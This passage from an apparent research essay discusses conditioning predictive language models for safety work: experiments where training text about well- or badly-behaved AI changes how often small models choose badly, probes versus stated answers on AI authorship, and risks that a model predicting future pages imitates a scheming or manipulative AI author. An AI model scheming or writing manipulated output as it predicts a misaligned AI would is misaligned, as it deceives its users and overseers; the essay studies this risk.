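| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 45% may mostly mean that a small model doesn't strongly favour either choice. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain as noise, and it carried over to situations that the added documents never described. It also lasted after the researchers trained the models further as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with well-behaved AI in its training text then chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose badly less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

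None of the scenarios had a date, but they show on a small scale the mechanism that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a model playing an AI does what its training text has led it to expect of one. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to keep AI authors out of the prediction altogether. These results suggest an easier fallback, changing what the model expects those authors to be like, although nobody has tried it with a model strong enough to predict an AI that schemes competently.

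### An assistant may not be predicting a dated page at all

Almost nobody uses a base model today. Developers first post-train it, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then with reinforcement learning that rewards answers people or other models prefer. The resulting model answers in its own voice, as an AI assistant. If you ask it for a page from the Alignment Forum of 2031, it will probably write what a helpful assistant would write in reply, rather than estimate what will be on that page. The author is then today's AI, whatever date you specify.

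Post-training also changes how models answer questions about authorship. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Laubrock asked each model in German whether a text came from a human or an AI and recorded the probabilities of the two answer words. He also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. He scored the answers and the probes with d′, a measure from psychology that is zero for guessing and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round.

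On newspaper articles, the probes reached a median d′ of 2.66. The models' own answers often scored near zero, and those of the post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01. Post-training lowered the answers' scores by 0.34 on average. In these small models, the answers are a poor guide to the information the models hold internally.

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of an AI author by ln 16, or 2.77, for any text. Base models moved by less than this, and most post-trained models moved by more. A date similarly tells the model how common AI authors are, so the same date may move a base model too little and its post-trained version too much. Testing one may therefore not show how the other behaves.

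### Is a fine-tuned model still a predictor?

Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning as a kind of conditioning, including reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The case for this is partly mathematical. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a text is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Comparing two texts gives

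new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

which has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in the place of the evidence. If one answer earns 3β more reward than another, training multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. A prompt would do the same if it contained an observation twenty times as likely to accompany the better answer. On this view, reinforcement learning shows the model the observation that a judge liked the answer, and the model predicts who would have written it.

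The equivalence fails if developers stop before the optimum or drop the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues say they are unsure that prediction is the best way to think about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even where the equivalence holds, it isn't very reassuring. Rewarding better and better research conditions the model on text that people are less and less likely to have written, which raises the odds of an AI author just as asking for such research in a prompt does. The reward also has no date, so developers can't make it safer by choosing a nearer one.

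Critics think the approach works only if models fit the predictor picture far more exactly than anyone has reason to expect. It's hard to tell from a prompt what a model has inferred, so users may not know which world they have asked for. That knowledge is supposed to be the approach's advantage over ordinary training. Users who try many prompts and keep the ones that give better research are selecting on results without understanding them, as reinforcement learning already does. To be useful, a model also needs information that it is an AI, so it may infer that an AI is writing even when the prompt asks for a human in 2031. It might then write as badly as it predicts an old AI would.

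The critics' other objection is that careful conditioning may deliver the same benefits only later, when models are more dangerous. Suppose GPT-6 could make safety research ten times as fast if its developers used every training method they know. Getting the same result by careful conditioning alone might take GPT-8, which would be more capable and more dangerous. Defenders grant most of this for today's models, but they answer that companies will build the larger models anyway, and then the risk of predicting a manipulated page will exist whatever people use the models for.

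A related dispute is about the characters a model can play. Optimists hold that these come from the training text and are about as clever as people, because no text shows how a misaligned superintelligence behaves. They think getting such a character out of a model would take a great deal of selection, and that the character would probably be incoherent. Others reply, much as in the chess example, that training a model to be more capable also selects for characters that could be that capable, and that the bad ones among them are worse than any we have met. On this view, current models misbehave in such cartoonish ways because training hasn't yet selected for much ability.

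The evidence so far fits the optimists' description of present models. Fable 5.2 mistook new AI systems for old ones, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models behaved in line with the text they were trained on. But both sides expect this at low levels of ability, so the evidence can't show which side is right.

### An experiment on the date

Part of the dispute could be settled with little effort. Hubinger and colleagues listed some of the relevant questions among their open problems, including whether a model that learns of a very advanced achievement credits it to people or to AIs. An experiment on that question would also need to vary the date.

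The researcher would write the header of a forum post, with a site, date and title but no text, and ask the model whether a human or an AI wrote the post. Only the date and the difficulty of the result in the title would change, with perhaps ten dates from 2016 to 2056 and four levels of difficulty, from a survey of known methods to a full solution. Repeating this for fifty topics, with the two answers in both orders, would make 4,000 prompts per model. Each prompt needs only the probability of one word, so the test would take very little compute.

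The outcome would be the log-odds of an AI author, as in Laubrock's study. One base model in that study labelled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written with the answers in one order and none of them with the answers in the other, so the researcher has to average over both orders. Telling each model that 20% or 80% of posts are by AI, as Laubrock did, would show how strongly it responds to any information about base rates. A probe could check whether the model has inferred something its answers don't show. The researcher should also offer "a joke or a piece of fiction" as a possible answer. Without it, a model that takes every page dated 2050 for a story written today would answer "human", which would be falsely reassuring.

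The theory predicts that the log-odds should rise with the date and with the difficulty, and that difficulty should matter less at later dates, because people have had longer to do the work. In the earlier illustration, people were 6.6 times as likely to have produced the modest result as the full solution after one year, 1.6 times after ten and 1.2 times after twenty. The log-odds gap between the hard and the easy request should therefore shrink from 1.9 to 0.5 to 0.1. A model that merely associates big claims with AI would show the same gap at every date.

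Researchers could also check models with old training data against reality. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the training text of OLMo 2 ends in December 2023, so its answers for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are forecasts. Researchers can now estimate how many posts from those years AI wrote. Desai and colleagues found that the best detectors wrongly flag almost no human texts.

The experiment would measure the probability of any AI author, not just a malign one, so its figures would be upper limits on the danger from AI bylines. It would miss people who write what an AI wants. It should cover base models and each stage of their post-training, since OLMo's developers publish both. If the log-odds of an AI author rise with the date in the base model but stay flat in the assistant, the choice of horizon matters only to people who still work with base models. If the log-odds rise with difficulty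 but not with the date in both models, users should worry about how much they ask for, not the year.
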